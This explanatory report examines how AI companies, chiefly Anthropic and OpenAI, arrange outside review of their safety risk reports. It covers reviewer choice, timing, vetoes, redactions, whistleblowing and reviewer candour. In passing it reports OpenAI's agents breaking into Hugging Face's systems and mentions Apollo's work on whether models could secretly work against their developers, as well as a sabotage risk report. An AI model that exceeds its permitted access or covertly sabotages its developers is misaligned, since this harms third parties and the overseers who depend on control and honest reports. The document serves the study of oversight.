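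An institute also has good reason to keep some findings secret, because a detailed account of how to get past a filter would help attackers. It can warn the company or its own government privately, which might stop a release, but a private warning doesn't help readers judge the company's report.

### Who chooses the reviewer and who pays

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, after consulting its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

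Under the policy, reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. It gives teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies as an example of whom to avoid. The word "entirely" makes this a weak test, because a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI companies would pass it and still have a strong reason to please them.

Payment is probably the easiest part of independence to get right. METR is funded by donations, and received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of its tests, but it discloses this and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

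The company's choice of reviewer is harder to counteract. Suppose four organisations are qualified to review Tarn's report, and each has a 30% chance of accepting a weak argument. If Tarn can guess how each would react, it has about a 76% chance of finding one that will accept it. The calculation is the same as for an unsafe model passing at least one of four tests. At Anthropic, the trust's approval is a check on this, but it works much better if the trustees ask which other reviewers the company considered.

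### When Anthropic must allow a review, and when it arrives

Anthropic calls outside review an experiment. It must complete an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can declare that a report meets the second condition.

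The first condition may soon hold. But Anthropic did not base its November announcement about the research threshold on any current model, so it could still argue that no model in its next report has crossed that threshold. The condition about redactions has a reasonable purpose, because outsiders can criticise a full report without an invitation. But they can't interview staff or check that the report is complete.

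Under this policy, Anthropic would remove material from the reviewer's copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material was sensitive. The reviewer would assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and could publish anything that was not confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. However, a review that the trust requests may be private.

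The timing is the weakest part. The board and the trust get the report only after its approval. Reviewers receive it within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their review may arrive 37 days after the board got it and even longer after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

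In practice, reviews have taken longer. METR officially began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, nine weeks later. Its two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report. METR tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5, but its judgement of the company's argument tends to come late. That judgement can still affect the next release or the continued use of a model.

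About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, this check covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass with a badly argued report if the right people approved it on time. Illinois's compulsory audits will have a similar limit. Such a check is still useful because it could reveal a skipped step that outsiders would otherwise miss.

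### Access and the right to publish

METR's earliest work with AI companies gave it no right to publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns readers not to think that METR audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on those models consisted of informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a release.

By the spring of 2026, METR could publish its reviews, but only with permission. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of its February report, and a right to redact it. It used neither, and the published review is quite critical. But a veto can distort what the public sees even if companies rarely use it. If ten honest reviews of a company's reports include four unfavourable ones, and the company blocks three of those, the public sees seven reviews, six of them favourable. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say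 publicly from the start that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if nothing had come out.

METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026 gave the companies no veto over the public report. But each company could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and dropped out.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full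 text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

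Other reviewers have fewer rights. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after its current review. Under its own principles for testing models, SecureBio keeps control of its analysis and public reports. The approval requirement is in tension with those principles, though SecureBio may not count reviewing a report as testing a model.

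OpenAI's terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes as good choices while arguing that they fall well short of Altman's promise:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
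- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that only staff use.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

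None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of such an evaluator. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but it can talk only to those OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no evaluator gets access to the company's Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

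Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But employees have no easy way to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replies that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

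| Arrangement | What the reviewer can see | Can the company stop publication? | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Unpublished documents and answers to questions | Yes | Sensitive information, though it removed nothing |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Strong internal models and unpublished facts about their use | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Any unpublished information about itself |
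| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No | Narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow investigation | Yes | Anything it will not approve |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Material on four agreed claims, and approved staff | No | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |

Even the best of these arrangements leaves the company a good deal of control. Anthropic had the right to redact evidence, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative for its November findings. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold data from Apollo itself for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Withheld data is harder for a reviewer to challenge than a redaction, because the reviewer may not know the data exists.

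### What employees can report

Employees often know things the company hasn't shown a reviewer. Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Any of them could notice that the public version omits something important, or that the report is wrong about a system they work on.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose among recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

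An internal review can be public too. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low, and Anthropic published a review of it by two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside one by METR. Being named gave the two employees a personal reason to be careful, although they worked for the same company as the people they were reviewing.

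A review depends on people's willingness to speak up. Suppose five employees at Tarn know about a serious error in a report, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If fear for their jobs cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 41%.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers matters for outside review. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

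The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The two groups were investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. Balesni later described outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise and getting no good answer.

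Each side could be partly right. Someone who talks to investigators every day may well pass on something the rules forbid, and a company may enforce those rules more strictly when the conversations embarrass it. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably tell a reviewer less, and their safest reply to almost any question is to refer it to someone else. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell the evaluators now working there.

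### Whether reviewers soften their findings

METR doesn't need the companies' money but does need their cooperation, and it has acknowledged that this affects its reports. In the pilot with four companies, METR objected to relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after comments from OpenAI. They told Reuters that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but that fear of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting.

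The fear of antagonising OpenAI was reasonable. The company had planned to give the investigators two days, but they ended up with six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had already antagonised the company, they might never have received it.

When reviewers soften their criticism to keep a company's goodwill, their approval loses more value as evidence than their criticism does. Suppose an independent reviewer criticises 90% of weak reports and 10% of strong ones, while a reviewer who depends on the company's goodwill criticises 50% and 5%. Criticism multiplies the odds that a report is weak by 9 if it comes from the independent reviewer (0.90/0.10) and by 10 if it comes from the dependent one (0.50/0.05). Approval multiplies the odds that a report is strong by 9 if it comes from the independent reviewer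 (0.90/0.10), but by only 1.9 if it comes from the dependent one (0.95/0.50). Readers can therefore give a dependent reviewer's criticism full weight but should discount its approval.

METR's record suggests that the discount should be modest for its reviews. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic still had a veto, and later wrote that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR more access between those two reviews. This shows that one company will tolerate criticism, at least while it wants to be known for openness, but another company could choose a different reviewer next time.

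Reviewers would depend less on companies' goodwill if they all insisted on the same terms. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. A company that dislikes one reviewer's terms can still look for another who asks for less.

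### Whether openness helps competitors and attackers

Companies reasonably worry that reviewers will pass trade secrets to rivals. METR works with several competing developers, and what it learns at one could be valuable to another. Anthropic keeps the six METR employees' work separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes further precautions, such as letting researchers see test transcripts only from models they have permission to use.

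A company that shares its secrets with outside reviewers gives attackers more organisations to target. METR, one such reviewer, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

This objection is much stronger against publishing secrets than against showing them to a few reviewers. At least 200 Anthropic employees already read the unredacted risk report, so six reviewers increase the number of readers by at most 3%. The reviewers are a greater concern if they can also see how Anthropic trains its models, which is presumably why they aren't allowed to see the models' design.

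Details that would help someone make a weapon should clearly be kept from the public. SecureBio withholds them from its own reports, but it does not let developers redact a result because it is unfavourable, and it tells readers whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. Telling readers this takes almost no effort, and reviewers could do the same when trade secrets are redacted.

Some precautions the companies have discussed would weaken the reviews. Reuters reports that they considered having their own employees watch the evaluators. An observer might prevent a leak, but few employees would criticise their company to an evaluator with a colleague in the room. The companies also considered banning evaluators from working for two of them at once. That would do less harm to candour, but qualified evaluators are already scarce, and some companies would have to settle for reviewers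 who know less.
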